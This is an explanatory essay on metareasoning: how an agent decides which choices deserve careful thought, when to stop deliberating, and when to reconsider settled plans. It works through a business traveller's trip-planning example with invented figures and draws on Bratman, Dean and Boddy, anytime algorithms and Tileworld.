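A decision picked at random has a 2% chance of being important, which is below the cut-off. The chance rises to 18 in 116, or about 16%, when the trigger fires, and falls to 2 in 884, or about 0.2%, when it doesn't. In this example, a sign is useful only if it is at least 2.45 times as common among important decisions as among unimportant ones. An uneasy feeling that accompanies 90% of important decisions and 40% of unimportant ones is only 2.25 times as common, so acting on it loses 160 units.

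She can usually make a trigger stricter or looser. Here are four possible settings, again with invented figures.

| Important decisions flagged | Unimportant decisions flagged | Hits | False alarms | Gain before the trigger's cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 1% | 12 | about 10 | 1,151 |
| 80% | 4% | 16 | about 39 | 1,404 |
| 90% | 10% | 18 | 98 | 1,310 |
| 95% | 20% | 19 | 196 | 920 |

The 80% setting is the best of the four. Raising it to 90% catches two additional important decisions, which gains 200 units, but adds about 59 false alarms, which lose 294 units. She should keep loosening the trigger only while more than one in 21 of the additional decisions it flags is important.

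She can use the same test to set the separate thresholds in Cariani's rule. Suppose her records show that careful thought was worthwhile one time in 40 (2.5%) when another week was €100 to €150 cheaper, and one time in 15 (about 6.7%) when it was €150 to €200 cheaper. Only the second rate is above 4.8%, so €150 is a sensible threshold for the fare.

The cut-off should be much lower for decisions where a mistake could be disastrous. If careful thought would gain 10,000 units instead of 100, she should flag a decision with only a 1 in 2,000 chance of needing it. A single cut-off would be too high for signing a mortgage or too low for choosing a seat.

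The cut-off should also rise when she is busy, because the same thinking then displaces more valuable work. If the displaced work is worth 20 units instead of 5, and the gain before subtracting that loss is still 105, the cut-off rises from about 5% to 19%. Norman and Long designed their agent so that its threshold for attending to a goal rises as it becomes busier.

She can reduce the effort the trigger itself takes by asking the easiest question first. Suppose a question that takes a tenth of a unit rules out 800 of the 980 unimportant decisions, and the full test, which takes half a unit, is run only on the rest and flags the same 116 as before. Together they take 200 units instead of 500, and the gain rises from 810 to 1,110.

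### What a flag should record

If the traveller's flag contained only the word "important", she would have to work out on Thursday what had worried her on Monday. The flag could also store the kind of details used in Norman and Long's design, where each goal has an alarm that records its deadline, its importance, how long it should take to achieve and the earliest time when it makes sense to act.

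The alarm's intensity rises in a straight line between the earliest sensible time to start on a goal and the latest time the agent could start and still finish. When the intensity reaches the agent's threshold, the agent considers the goal. The goal's importance sets the alarm's maximum intensity, so a busy agent may ignore an unimportant goal even at its deadline. In one example, a hero is hungry at lunchtime while a train approaches a woman tied to the tracks. Both alarms are close to their maximum, but the maximum for the rescue is much higher.

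For a decision, a useful flag would look something like this:

| Entry | What the traveller writes for the date |
|---|---|
| Question | Is the second week of May the right week to go? |
| Dependents | Flights, hotel, childcare and meetings; about 900 units to redo |
| Deadline | Friday at 5 p.m., when she intends to book the flights |
| Thinking budget | One hour |
| What clears it | She has checked the school calendar, heard from her colleagues and chosen a week, or the trip is off |

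The question should be specific enough that she can tell when she has answered it. "Think about the trip" could go on for ever.

She can use the list of dependents to see which bookings to put off until she has thought about the date, and when the flag is no longer useful. If the visit turns into a video call, for example, most of the dependents disappear and she can clear the flag without further thought.

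The date has no obvious deadline, so the traveller has to choose one. In Norman and Long's scheme, an alarm's intensity rises as the time to act approaches, so an important matter without a deadline could wait indefinitely. She can use the moment just before the first expensive booking. If that is 5 p.m. on Friday and she needs an hour to decide, she has to start by 4 p.m. If she has also promised three hours of that afternoon to other work, she has to start by 1 p.m. Norman and Long's agent makes the same allowance by adding the time it has already committed to the current time when it evaluates each alarm.

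The thinking budget keeps a flagged decision from taking up the whole week. It also helps her choose when to think about it, since a question that needs an hour won't fit into the ten minutes before a meeting.

Without a rule for clearing the flag, she would keep returning to a question she had already answered. Norman and Long's agent turns an alarm down when it starts working on the goal. The alarm then grows again, prompting the agent to check on progress, and the agent deletes it once it has achieved the goal or no longer needs to. The traveller should also decide what to do if she still hasn't found the hour by Friday. She could book the default week, or put off the booking if a delay would do less harm than a mistake.

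### Adjusting the trigger from experience

Bratman and colleagues suggest that an agent might adjust the thresholds of her own override, raising them if she realises she is spending too much time on fruitless deliberation and lowering them if she notices too many missed opportunities.

An unnecessary flag doesn't by itself show that the thresholds are too low. At the best setting in the table, 39 of the 55 flagged decisions don't need careful thought. An agent whose flags were nearly always justified would probably be missing important decisions, and a miss does much more harm than unnecessary thought.

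She should also avoid reacting to every case. Important decisions are rare, so even 1,000 decisions provide little evidence about what share of the important ones she catches. If her trigger flags 80% of important decisions on average, it will usually flag between 14 and 18 of the 20 in that sample, so she can learn almost nothing from a drop from 17 to 15.

The more serious difficulty is that missed decisions are much harder to notice than false alarms. When the traveller spends an hour on a decision and ends up with the default, she knows she has spent the hour. If she goes in May without thinking about the date, she will eventually discover a clash with an exam, but if the trip is decent, she may never learn that June would have been far better.

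This will tend to make the trigger too strict. Suppose she is using the 80% setting and considers moving to the 60% one. She would avoid about 29 false alarms, saving 147 units, but miss four more important decisions, losing 400. If she notices only a quarter of her losses from misses, the 400 looks like 100 and the stricter setting looks better. She would switch and be 253 units worse off.

One remedy is to audit a random sample of the decisions she didn't flag. Before acting on each sampled decision, she runs the careful procedure and records whether it changed her choice and by how much. The sample has to be random, or she at least has to know each decision's chance of selection. If she audits only the decisions that worry her, she will learn nothing about the ones that should have worried her but didn't.

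Someone else could do the audit later. Bratman and colleagues note that a designer or other observer may be able to work out what an agent would have decided if she had deliberated, given her beliefs and desires at the time. The auditor should use what the agent knew then and ignore how things turned out, since a strike can still spoil a well-chosen week.

Audits suit agents that make very many decisions. At the 80% setting, the traveller leaves about 945 decisions in 1,000 unflagged, including four important ones. If she audits one in 20 of the unflagged decisions, she will look at 47, lose more than 200 units and probably find no misses. A program that makes a million similar decisions could audit one in 1,000 of those it didn't flag. It would find about four misses in 945 audits and lose about 4,300 units, less than half a per cent of what it gains from the trigger. The traveller could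 get some of the same benefit by pooling her records with other business travellers.

A small audit of unflagged decisions can find no important ones even when the trigger is missing many. If 1% of unflagged decisions were important, the trigger would be missing nearly half of all important decisions, yet an audit of 300 unflagged decisions would still have about a 1 in 20 chance of finding none.

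The agent can learn more from the same number of audits by concentrating on decisions that came close to triggering a flag. Suppose she audits half of those and one in 100 of the rest. To estimate the total number of misses, she counts each miss she finds among the close cases as two and each one she finds elsewhere as 100. She still needs to audit some decisions that came nowhere near the threshold, because only those audits can reveal a kind of important decision that her trigger doesn't recognise at all.

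## Running the careful procedure and knowing when to stop

On Thursday the traveller has a free hour to work on the question she flagged, which is whether the second week of May is the right week to go. To choose better, she has to do things her quick procedure left out. If she only goes over her reasons for the default, she could end up surer of it without having learned anything.

### What the careful procedure adds

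Her quick procedure was to pick the first free week in her calendar. That could have gone wrong in several ways, and each needs different work to fix.

| What she does | Mistake it can correct | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Generates more options | The best option was never on her list | She considers two weeks in June as well |
| Follows consequences further | She missed a later effect of an option | She would get home the night before a grant deadline |
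| Checks assumptions | She is relying on something false | She thinks the exams are in June, but the school has moved them |
| Gathers evidence | Her estimates are too rough | She asks her colleagues which weeks suit them instead of guessing |
| Holds back dependent commitments | None, but any mistake she finds will be cheaper to correct | She doesn't book the flights until she has finished |

Extra work on one step of the procedure seldom makes up for skipping another. If the traveller is wrong about the exams, working through more consequences of a mid-May trip only gives her a more detailed plan for the wrong week. She can't check every assumption, but she can ask of each one whether her choice would change if it were false. She probably assumes that her colleagues' office has a lift, and she can leave that unchecked because it wouldn't affect her choice.

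Extra options bring diminishing returns. Suppose the true values of the possible weeks follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 20 units. If she can judge them accurately, the better of two weeks will on average be 11 units better than one picked at random, and the best of five will be 23 units better, with the fifth week adding less than 3 of those units.

Rough judgements make a long list less useful. If her errors are as large as the real differences between weeks, the week that scores highest out of five will seem 33 units better than average but will really be only 16 better, because she will have picked it partly by overestimating it. So when she adds options, she also needs better evidence about the ones that come out on top.

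She needn't hold back everything while she thinks, since she will need a valid passport whichever week she picks.

### Having an answer ready at any moment

She may not get the full hour. If she spends twenty minutes filling in a table of five weeks without comparing any, and someone then calls her away, she has nothing better than her default. She could instead keep track of the best week so far and replace it whenever she finds a better one.

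In *An Analysis of Time-Dependent Planning*, Dean and Boddy (1988) gave the name "anytime algorithm" to a procedure that gives some answer whenever it stops, and whose answers improve in a regular way the longer it runs. The agent can also suspend the procedure and resume it later with almost no loss.

Their example is a robot that sorts objects on a conveyor belt. Each object comes into view from behind a partition, and the robot must classify it before it reaches the end of the belt. The longer the robot analyses an image, the more likely it is to be right, but objects arrive at irregular intervals, so the time available varies. A method that needs ten seconds and gives no answer before then is useless when the robot has eight.

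A performance profile describes how good an algorithm's answer is likely to be after a given amount of time. Dean and Boddy distinguish several shapes. Quality may jump once, when the algorithm finishes, or rise in a straight line, perhaps up to a limit. It may also rise quickly at first and then more slowly (diminishing returns). An algorithm with a single jump works well if the time available hardly changes and few other tasks compete for that time. Otherwise, a robot can do much better with an algorithm that improves gradually.

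Boella (2002), in *Decision Theoretic Planning and the Bounded Rationality of BDI Agents*, combined an anytime planner with Bratman's account of intentions. The planner starts with broad plans, such as travelling in May or in June, and calculates the highest and lowest value each could have, depending on the details. If June is worth between 40 and 55 units and May between 60 and 100, the planner can rule out June without examining its weeks. It then breaks May into weeks and compares those.

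Each round narrows the limits but takes longer than the last, because the plans grow longer, and every plan loses value as time passes. The planner stops when another round would lose more than it gained. The best plan so far then becomes the agent's intention, even if some details are still undecided.

Boella uses this design to answer Bratman's argument that an intention isn't simply the agent's strongest desire, since an agent can have a strongest desire without having settled what to do. In Boella's design, the limit on thinking settles the question, because the agent stops looking for another plan when looking further isn't worth the effort.

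### When the next ten minutes are worth less than they cost

Let Q(t) be the expected gain from t minutes of thinking, and C(t) the value of what those minutes use up. The traveller wants to stop when Q(t) − C(t) is at its highest. Thinking for a further Δ minutes raises this difference only if

Q(t + Δ) − Q(t) > C(t + Δ) − C(t)

Suppose each minute of thinking gains her less than the last, and what she gives up to spend it doesn't fall. Then once a minute isn't worth spending, no later minute will be, so she should stop as soon as the next one would gain her less than she gives up.

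The table gives an invented profile for the date. As before, she loses 900 units if the date is wrong and 20 units for each hour of thought, or about 3.3 units for every ten minutes.

| Minutes of thought | Chance that the date is wrong | Gain so far | Gain from the last ten minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 0 | – |
| 10 | 12% | 72 | 72 |
| 20 | 9% | 99 | 27 |
| 30 | 7% | 117 | 18 |
| 40 | 6% | 126 | 9 |
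| 50 | 5.4% | 131.4 | 5.4 |
| 60 | 5% | 135 | 3.6 |
| 70 | 4.8% | 136.8 | 1.8 |

She should stop after an hour, since another ten minutes would gain her only 1.8 units. More than half the benefit comes from the first ten minutes, when she checks the school calendar. If fares were also rising by 9 units every ten minutes, each ten minutes of deliberation would subtract about 12 units, and she should stop after half an hour.

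A real profile may be flat for a while, for instance while she waits for her colleagues to reply. The rule then makes her stop too early, for the same reason that one-step lookahead did in the tornado example. To avoid this, she should stop only when she expects no later stopping point to give a higher Q(t) − C(t) than she already has.

Svegliato, Wray and Zilberstein, in *Meta-Level Control of Anytime Algorithms with Online Performance Prediction*, measured how much it helps to look beyond the next step when deciding whether to stop. One program searched for a short round trip through 50 to 90 cities, while another checked its progress about every tenth of a second and decided when to interrupt it. The average loss of value was 14% to 57% with rules that considered only the next step, depending on the number of cities and how the rule predicted progress, and 1% to 4% with rules that considered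 all later stopping points. The researchers deliberately avoided cases where it was obviously best to stop at once or run to the end, so the difference would often be smaller in practice.

### Watching progress while thinking

If the traveller fixes her hour in advance and sticks to it, she relies on a performance profile. That profile is an average, and this year's date may be easier or harder to settle than usual. *Monitoring the progress of anytime problem-solving* explains that checking progress can help when the agent is unsure how quickly its answer will improve.

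In the profile above, the chance of a mistake after ten minutes is 12%. That figure might average two equally common kinds of case. In easy cases, where the calendar is clear and every colleague is free, the chance is already down to 4%. In hard cases, it is still 20%.

| After ten minutes | Chance of a mistake if she stops | Chance if she uses the other fifty minutes | Gain from continuing | Cost of continuing |
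|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy case | 4% | 3% | 9 | 16.7 |
| Hard case | 20% | 7% | 117 | 16.7 |

She should stop in the easy case, which saves her 7.7 units, and continue in the hard one. Since half the cases are easy, checking her progress after ten minutes gains her 3.8 units on average. If the check itself uses up more than that, she should skip it and think for the full hour.

*Monitoring and control of anytime algorithms* (Hansen and Zilberstein, 2001) presents a method that includes the overhead of checking an algorithm's progress. The method also accounts for uncertainty about the algorithm's performance and its environment, and is based on planning more than one step ahead.

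Hansen and Zilberstein's method needs a performance profile, which can be hard to get. According to Svegliato and colleagues, a designer often has to run the algorithm to completion on more than a thousand problems, which can take days or weeks if the problems are difficult, and has to start again whenever the algorithm changes. Svegliato and colleagues instead fitted a simple curve to the algorithm's progress on the current problem and used it to predict further progress. On the round-trip problems, their average loss was between 1.1% and 1.6%, compared with 1.8% to 3.7% for Hansen and Zilberstein's method. Looking beyond the next step mattered far more than how progress was predicted.

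The traveller will never take a thousand trips, so she too has to judge by her recent progress. If the last ten minutes barely changed her view of the weeks, the next ten probably won't either. But she should check whether she has been doing only one kind of work. Comparing fares for the fifth time tells her almost nothing new, but opening the school calendar might, if she hasn't done so yet.

### Dividing an hour among several flagged decisions

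By Thursday she may have flagged other decisions besides the date, such as who will look after her daughter and what her talk will be about. This table shows what she would gain from each successive ten minutes of thought.

| Stretch of thinking | Date | Childcare | Topic of the talk |
|---|---|---|---|
| First ten minutes | 72 | 40 | 24 |
| Second | 27 | 20 | 12 |
| Third | 18 | 10 | 6 |
| Fourth | 9 | 5 | 3 |

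Dean and Boddy's rule is to work at each moment on the decision where a little more thought would gain the most. With one hour, she should give thirty minutes to the date, twenty to the childcare and ten to the talk, for a total gain of 201 units. If she took the decisions in order of importance and finished each before starting the next, she would spend the whole hour on the date and gain only 135. Splitting the hour equally would gain 195, so a rough split is usually good enough.

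When the decisions have different deadlines, the rule works backwards from the latest deadline. Suppose the childcare agency closes in ten minutes. The fifty minutes after that can go only to the date and the talk, and the best five stretches for those two gain 153 units. The first ten minutes then go to the childcare, which gains 40 and brings the total to 193.

Dean and Boddy proved that a version of this rule comes as close to the best division of time as the agent likes, if the stretches are short enough. They assumed diminishing returns, no loss from switching and decisions that don't affect one another. The traveller's decisions break the last assumption, because a carer who is free in May may be busy in June. If she thinks about the childcare first and then moves the trip, she may have to rethink the childcare. She should usually think about a decision before the ones that depend on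 it, even if this makes the division of time look slightly worse.

### How thinking should grow with the stakes

If a hundred times as much depended on a choice, the traveller should think about it for longer, but not a hundred times as long. The example of the two similar hotels shows why. Let D be how much better one hotel is than the other for a single stay. Before she reads any reviews, her belief about D has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of t. She will use the hotel she chooses for N stays.

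Each review gives her the true difference plus a random error. Let k be the variance of that error divided by t², the variance of her belief. Before she starts, the estimate she will have after n reviews has a standard deviation of t√(n/(n + k)). For a mean of zero, the earlier formula for the value of thinking reduces to the standard deviation divided by √(2π), so the reviews are worth

gain = (Nt/√(2π)) × √(n/(n + k))

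If each review costs her c, she should read until one more would add only c. When n is much larger than k, this gives

n ≈ √(Ntk / (2c√(2π)))

The best number of reviews therefore grows roughly as the square root of N. Here are the figures for t = 1, k = 4 and c = 0.001.

| Stays | Best number of reviews | Cost of reading them | Expected loss from mistakes that remain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25 | 0.025 | 0.029 |
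| 100 | about 280 | 0.28 | 0.28 |
| 10,000 | about 2,820 | 2.8 | 2.8 |

If the number of stays grows a hundredfold, she should read about eleven times as many reviews, and each further hundredfold increase calls for almost exactly ten times as many. This is because more reading makes mistakes both rarer and smaller. Once she has read a lot, she will choose the worse hotel only if the two are almost equally good, so she loses little. Doubling the number of reviews roughly halves her remaining loss, and she has read enough when that loss is about equal to the value of the time she has spent reading.

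The same calculation could apply to a clinical trial, where participants provide the observations and N is the number of later patients who will receive whichever treatment does better. If each participant adds the same cost, a disease with 10,000 future patients justifies a trial about ten times as large as a disease with 100 does.

All this assumes that errors in different reviews are independent. If every reviewer stayed in winter and she is going in May, they may all be wrong in the same direction. When this shared error is as large as her initial uncertainty, even unlimited reviews are worth only 71% as much to her as perfect information. She then needs to check whether the winter reviews apply to May, and reading more of them won't help with that.

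High stakes justify even less extra thought when a near-tie is impossible. Say she knows that one hotel is exactly 1 unit better per stay, but not which. She can then use the statistician Abraham Wald's sequential test, updating the odds that a given hotel is better after each review and stopping once they favour either hotel strongly enough. With the other assumptions unchanged, she should stop at about 500 to 1 for one stay and 50,000 to 1 for a hundred. But each review typically multiplies the odds in favour of the better hotel by about 1.65, so reaching the higher threshold takes only about nine more reviews.

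| Stays | Reviews when the difference could be any size | Average number when one hotel is exactly 1 unit better |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25 | 12 |
| 100 | about 280 | 22 |
| 10,000 | about 2,820 | 31 |

In the last column, the amount of reading grows as the logarithm of N, mainly because she is looking for a difference of a fixed size, which quickly becomes easy to detect. When the difference could be any size, higher stakes make it worthwhile to look for smaller and smaller ones. Wald's test also reduces the reading by letting her stop early. If she had to fix the number of reviews in advance, she would need two to three times as many, but the number would still grow logarithmically.

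Stopping early also helps in the first case, because she can finish quickly when one hotel is clearly better. Detecting a difference of size d takes roughly 1/d² reviews and gains her about Nd, so the effort is worthwhile only for differences larger than about (c/N)^(1/3). Her average amount of reading then grows roughly as the cube root of N, which is slower than the square root but still much faster than the logarithm.

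Whether the traveller's daughter has an exam in the second week of May is a question of the second kind. The traveller can look at the timetable and perhaps ring the school to confirm it. Even if the trip were a hundred times as important, she would hardly need more than a third check.

### Which future decisions to think through in advance

The trip will bring further decisions, such as what to do if her flight is cancelled or a colleague falls ill. She can think about them before she goes or wait to see which ones arise. The investor in the model by Bolton and Faure-Grimaud has the same choice. With two possible circumstances, they found three patterns of thinking that can be best:

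- An investor who thinks on the spot starts the project at once and thinks only about the circumstance that arises.
- An investor who thinks step by step works through one circumstance first. If she finds a good way to handle it, she starts the project. Otherwise she works through the other one too.
- An investor who plans completely works through both circumstances before she starts.

Which option is best depends partly on the cost of setting up the project. In this invented example, the two circumstances are equally likely. In each, a safe method returns 100 units, while a risky one is equally likely to return 140 or 70, and she can find out which only by thinking. The circumstance becomes clear one period after she invests, and each period reduces present values by 10%. Thinking through a circumstance takes long enough to reduce them by another 10% on average.

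| Set-up cost | Never thinks | Thinks on the spot | Thinks step by step | Plans completely |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 64.5 | **67.2** | 64.7 | 63.2 |
| 55 | 39.5 | 42.2 | **43.3** | 42.9 |
| 80 | 14.5 | 17.2 | 21.9 | **22.7** |

Any delay in starting a project with a cheap set-up loses more than a faster response would gain, because the project is so profitable. When the set-up is expensive, a delay also postpones a large payment.

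The step-by-step investor stops after good news because the news makes the project more valuable, so she loses more by delaying further. She behaves like Simon's house-seller, who accepts the first satisfactory offer. But her standard for what is satisfactory follows from the cost of delay, which answers the common complaint that Simon's aspiration levels are arbitrary.

Bolton and Faure-Grimaud show that an investor shouldn't think about a circumstance beforehand if she would start the project whatever she learned about it. When there are many circumstances, this rules out planning ahead altogether. In the example above, it does so once there are nine equally likely circumstances if the set-up cost is 80, or three if the cost is 55.

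They also worked out which circumstances she should think about first. Other things being equal, she should start with the most likely ones, because she will probably use the answer. She should prefer easy problems to hard ones, partly because she may never have to solve the hard ones. She should also think early about circumstances with high returns, because good news about them is most likely to justify starting the project, and about urgent ones, because less urgent problems leave time for thought after they arise.

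By these standards, the traveller should work out what to do about a cancelled flight before she leaves home. A cancellation is fairly likely and easy to plan for, and at the airport she might have only minutes before other passengers take the remaining seats. If a restaurant is closed, she can look for another that evening.

The model also implies that fast thinkers plan ahead less than slow ones, because they lose little by thinking on the spot. When the returns in different circumstances tend to be similar, a person may think about one circumstance and assume the rest are like it. She then plans more than someone who thinks only on the spot, but she also makes more mistakes, which can look like overconfidence.

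The rule about stopping on good news applies only when there is a single irreversible project that is worth starting in any case. Bolton and Faure-Grimaud note that a person choosing among several projects may do best to stop on bad news. For example, a traveller choosing between May and June who discovers an exam in May can choose June without further thought.

### When sound deliberation does harm

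People sometimes reason worse because they try too hard. Even when every step is correct, deliberation can do harm if the situation changes before the agent acts.

The simplest case is a missed deadline. Dean and Boddy separate the time an agent needs to make a decision from the time it needs to carry it out, which can differ between options. Suppose the traveller has to book by 5 p.m. on Friday. A trip in June needs her head of department's signature, which takes a day, but a trip in May doesn't. If she thinks until Friday morning and correctly concludes that June is better, she can no longer choose it, because she had to finish comparing the two by 5 p.m. on Thursday.

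In other cases there is no fixed deadline, but waiting makes things worse. In *Metareasoning for Planning Under Uncertainty*, Lin, Kolobov and colleagues give the example of a Mars rover planning its route as a sandstorm approaches. They treat thinking as an action with its own effects. At each step the rover either follows its current plan or does nothing while it thinks. Doing nothing could mean staying where it is or, for another machine, drifting on a wave. The value of thinking therefore depends on what the storm may do in the meantime.

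Their program estimates this value by looking only one step ahead. That shortcut did badly in the round-trip tests, but Lin and colleagues report that it worked well in theirs. A likely reason is that their agent can think again after acting, so stopping early is less of a mistake than in the round-trip tests, where the first interruption was final.

Delay can also help a rival. Suppose the traveller and another visitor both want to give their talks on Tuesday, and the only other slot is on Thursday. Tuesday is worth 100 units to each of them and Thursday 40. If both publicly insist on Tuesday, the organiser cancels both talks and they get nothing. If neither insists, they toss a coin, and each gets 70 units on average.

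The other visitor knows that the traveller is still thinking and that she responds sensibly to facts, so he announces that he will speak on Tuesday or not at all. Her best reply is to take Thursday, since 40 units is better than nothing. Compared with the coin toss, he gains 30 units and she loses 30. She has made no error, and his plan works because he can rely on her to reason well.

Once she sees this, she may be tempted to make an announcement of her own before he does. The usual name for such a contest is a commitment race. If she thinks there is a chance p that he is about to commit, then

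committing at once is worth 100(1 − p)

continuing to think is worth 40p + 70(1 − p)

Committing is better whenever p is below 3/7, or about 43%. If both visitors reason this way, the stable outcome is for each to commit at once with probability 3/7. They then collide 18% of the time and average 57 units each, when they could have had 70 each if both had waited. Both have also committed before thinking about whether Tuesday is the better day.

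### What to settle before thinking starts

The agent can avoid much of this harm by making a few decisions in advance. The traveller already has a deadline for choosing the date and a default if she misses it, but she may need an earlier deadline for some options, such as June. She can also look for ways to keep her options open while she thinks, such as a refundable fare or a deadline extension. A day's extension is worth buying if it costs less than she expects to gain from the extra thought.

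Rivals are harder, because she has to influence what they do before they act. The best remedy is a procedure that removes the advantage of going first. If the organiser says beforehand that he will ignore announcements and toss a coin on Friday, neither visitor gains by rushing. If there is no such procedure, she can avoid revealing whether she has made up her mind, though that won't help if the other visitor can guess.

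She can also decide in advance how to respond to anyone who rushes. Suppose she announces that if someone grabs Tuesday, she will insist on Tuesday too with probability r. Grabbing it is then worth 100(1 − r) to the rival. This is less than the 70 units from the coin toss if r is above 30%, so she can deter rushing without being certain to retaliate.

The policy works only if the rival hears of it and believes it before he commits. If he doesn't, a policy with r just above 30% loses her about 12 units on average, because she sometimes ends up with nothing instead of Thursday. If he has announced the same kind of policy, each may see the other's announcement as an attempt to grab Tuesday.

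## Keeping or reopening a decision that other plans rest on

The traveller has reason to choose her week carefully, because her flights, hotel and meetings will depend on it. Once she has arranged them, she has reason to keep the date, since moving it would mean redoing them.

In *Planning and the Stability of Intention*, Bratman shows how plans build up around a decision, using the example of his own intention to fly home to San Francisco on a Sunday evening. He can't take the afternoon limousine to the airport because he is seeing an old friend then, so he will take a cab or a bus afterwards. His spouse plans to meet him when he lands. If he reopens the choice of flight, he has to check each alternative against these plans and find a new way to the airport. That can take a lot of extra reasoning and may upset arrangements that already fit together.

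Suppose the traveller expects the other week to be 100 units worse than her default, with a standard deviation of 200. Before she arranges anything, perfect deliberation is worth about 40 units, as in the earlier example. Let D be how much better the other week is and R the cost of redoing whatever depends on the date. She will now switch only if D is greater than R, so perfect deliberation is worth

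E[max(D − R, 0)]

| Arranged so far | Cost of changing the date | Value of perfect deliberation |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 40 |
| Childcare | 100 | 17 |
| Childcare and meetings | 250 | 3 |
| Childcare, meetings and hotel | 450 | 0.2 |
| Childcare, meetings, hotel, flights and the train to the airport | 900 | Less than 0.0001 |

An hour's thought, which uses 20 units, can be worthwhile before she arranges the childcare but not afterwards, even though the childcare is one of the easier arrangements to redo. Careful thought therefore takes the least effort before she makes any commitment that depends on the date, when she can act on what she learns without redoing anything and has no other plans to check it against. If she has to start booking before she can settle the date, she should leave the arrangements that are hardest to redo until last.

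The table assumes that she learns nothing new unless she stops to think. If a colleague tells her that the other week would suit everyone far better, her estimate of D rises, and reopening the choice may be worthwhile even after she has booked the flights.

### What she has spent and what she would still have to spend

Someone who refuses to change a plan because she has already put a lot into it may be committing the sunk cost fallacy, which is treating a cost she can't recover as a reason to continue. The rising cost of changing the date is not a sunk cost, because she would only have to spend it if she made the change.

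The same flights can be a real cost of one change and a sunk cost for another. Suppose the traveller has paid 400 units for non-refundable flights in May. If she moves the trip to June, she has to pay another 400 for new flights. But if she is deciding whether to cancel the trip, the flights are irrelevant, because she can't recover the 400 units whether she goes or not. If going would bring her 300 units of benefit and use up 350 more units of time and money, she should stay at home.

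She should also leave out any arrangement she would have to redo anyway. If her carer falls ill, she needs new childcare whether she travels in May or June, so the cost of moving the fully booked trip falls from 900 units to 800. In general, she can compare the total she would have to spend from today under each option, leaving out the hours she has already spent planning the May trip.

### Habits of reconsideration

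The philosopher Donald Davidson compared an intention to an interim report, which gives the agent's view of what to do given what she knows so far. He saw no general reason to act on the intention once that view turned out to be wrong. Bratman thinks the comparison leaves out the drawbacks of reconsidering and the benefits of stable plans.

He gives the example of someone who has decided to go to the theatre instead of a piano concert. The person has to reconsider if he discovers that he can't go, perhaps because the theatre has closed, but has no reason to if he reads a good review of the play. The difficult cases lie in between, such as when the tickets are more expensive than he thought, or when he hears on the way that a string quartet is playing nearby.

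In these cases, reconsidering is worthwhile only if it would change his plan and the improvement would outweigh the time and effort of reconsidering. He usually can't tell this beforehand, and he can't keep stopping to deliberate about it, so he relies on habits, such as noticing some changes and ignoring others. Bratman considers such a habit reasonable if its expected long-run effect on what the agent rationally wants is good enough. When a reasonable habit leads the agent to keep an intention without reconsidering, keeping it is reasonable too, even if reconsidering would have led to something better.

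Keeping to plans has long-run benefits besides saving thought. If a friend rarely reopens her lunch plans, Bratman will be more willing to make plans with her and go out of his way to keep them. Someone starting a book can justify early sacrifices more easily if she knows that she won't treat every setback as an excuse to drop it. The traveller's colleagues will be more willing to rearrange their classes if she seldom moves a trip. Their willingness is a future benefit of keeping to her plans, so she can count it as a reason to keep them without committing the sunk cost fallacy.

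### A good habit in a plainly bad instance

Suppose the traveller ignores small changes to a trip once she has booked it. This habit works well because most messages she gets are about slightly cheaper fares or better hotels. Then her four colleagues write that they will all be at a conference elsewhere in the second week of May. She could still go, but the trip would lose nearly all its value, say 2,000 units. Moving it would normally use up 900 units, but 150 of those are for rearranging the meetings, which she now has to do anyway, so moving it would use up only 750 more. Keeping the date because the habit is generally a good one would clearly be a mistake.

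The traveller's fixed rule for sorting decisions faced the same objection that the philosopher J. J. C. Smart raised against rule utilitarianism, the view that people should follow the rules with the best overall consequences. Smart argued that if breaking a promise to a dying person on a desert island would do more good than keeping it, a utilitarian who keeps it for the sake of the rule is guilty of "superstitious rule-worship".

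On Bratman's account, if it is obvious to an agent that reconsidering is worthwhile, and she has no special reason to distrust her judgement, she has to reconsider regardless of her habits. He thinks reasonable habits normally include an exception for such cases, but he can't guarantee it, since a habit without the exception might sometimes have better results, so he makes the requirement independent of them. Under this rule, the traveller should reopen the date as soon as she reads her colleagues' message. If her habit of skimming such messages made her miss it, she would lose just as much by keeping the date, but Bratman would still count keeping it as reasonable, provided the habit was reasonable.

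The philosopher Richard Holton's rules of thumb help people decide when to distrust their judgement. He is mainly concerned with resolutions, which are intentions formed to withstand later temptation. Roughly, he thinks people should tend to reconsider a resolution when their reasons for it no longer hold, when circumstances differ in important ways from what they expected, or when they made a serious mistake in forming it. They should tend not to reconsider when they face the temptation they meant to resist, or when their judgement is likely to be worse than it was when they formed the resolution.

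The colleagues' absence is an important change in circumstances, so Holton's rules give the same answer as Bratman's. Suppose instead that nothing has changed, but the traveller is tired the night before an early flight and it seems obvious to her that she should stay at home. She should reconsider under Bratman's condition about obvious cases, taken alone. Under Holton's rules, she has reason to distrust that feeling, both because she is tired and because she may have foreseen it when she booked.

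Millgram explains in *Planning, Time, and Self-Governance* that Bratman came to think his earlier argument left the agent open to the charge of plan-worship, so he looked for a further reason to keep to a plan in a particular case. Bratman added that people care about governing their own lives and that planning is central to how they do so, which gives them a reason to respect their plans each time. Millgram doubts that people care about this as much as the argument requires, since many readily give up control by having children or taking jobs that leave them subject to an employer's whims. A battalion commander acting on someone else's orders also makes a mistake if he plans badly, and Millgram expects the explanation of his mistake to be the same as for anyone else.

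### Whether to build a machine that never makes exceptions

An agent can sometimes gain from being unable to reconsider. In a puzzle by the philosopher Gregory Kavka, a billionaire offers someone a million dollars if, at midnight, she intends to drink a toxin the next afternoon. The toxin would make her ill but do no lasting harm. She would get the money in the morning, so by the afternoon she would have nothing to gain from drinking. If she knows that she will change her mind, she can't form the intention at midnight and doesn't get the money.

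The philosopher Edward McClennen argued that she should adopt a policy of sticking to such plans and then drink the toxin, because someone with that policy wins the million. He thought Bratman's own reasoning supported this, since the policy coordinates what she does at midnight with what she does the next afternoon. Bratman disagrees because by the afternoon it is obvious that drinking would only make her ill, so his condition about obvious cases applies and she should not drink.

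He suggests a different answer for someone designing an artificial agent. The designer only has to choose the policy with the best long-run results and build it in, even if that policy never allows exceptions. She doesn't have to justify each of the machine's actions as well as the policy. But if the machine can assess both its policies and its individual actions, it faces the same conflict as the person with the toxin, and the designer has to decide which assessment will control its actions.

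### Testing reconsideration policies in Tileworld

The designer then needs to know which policy gets the best results, and researchers have used Tileworld to measure this. Pollack and Ringuette built Tileworld so that they could vary both the agent and its environment. They expected the best policy to depend largely on the environment.

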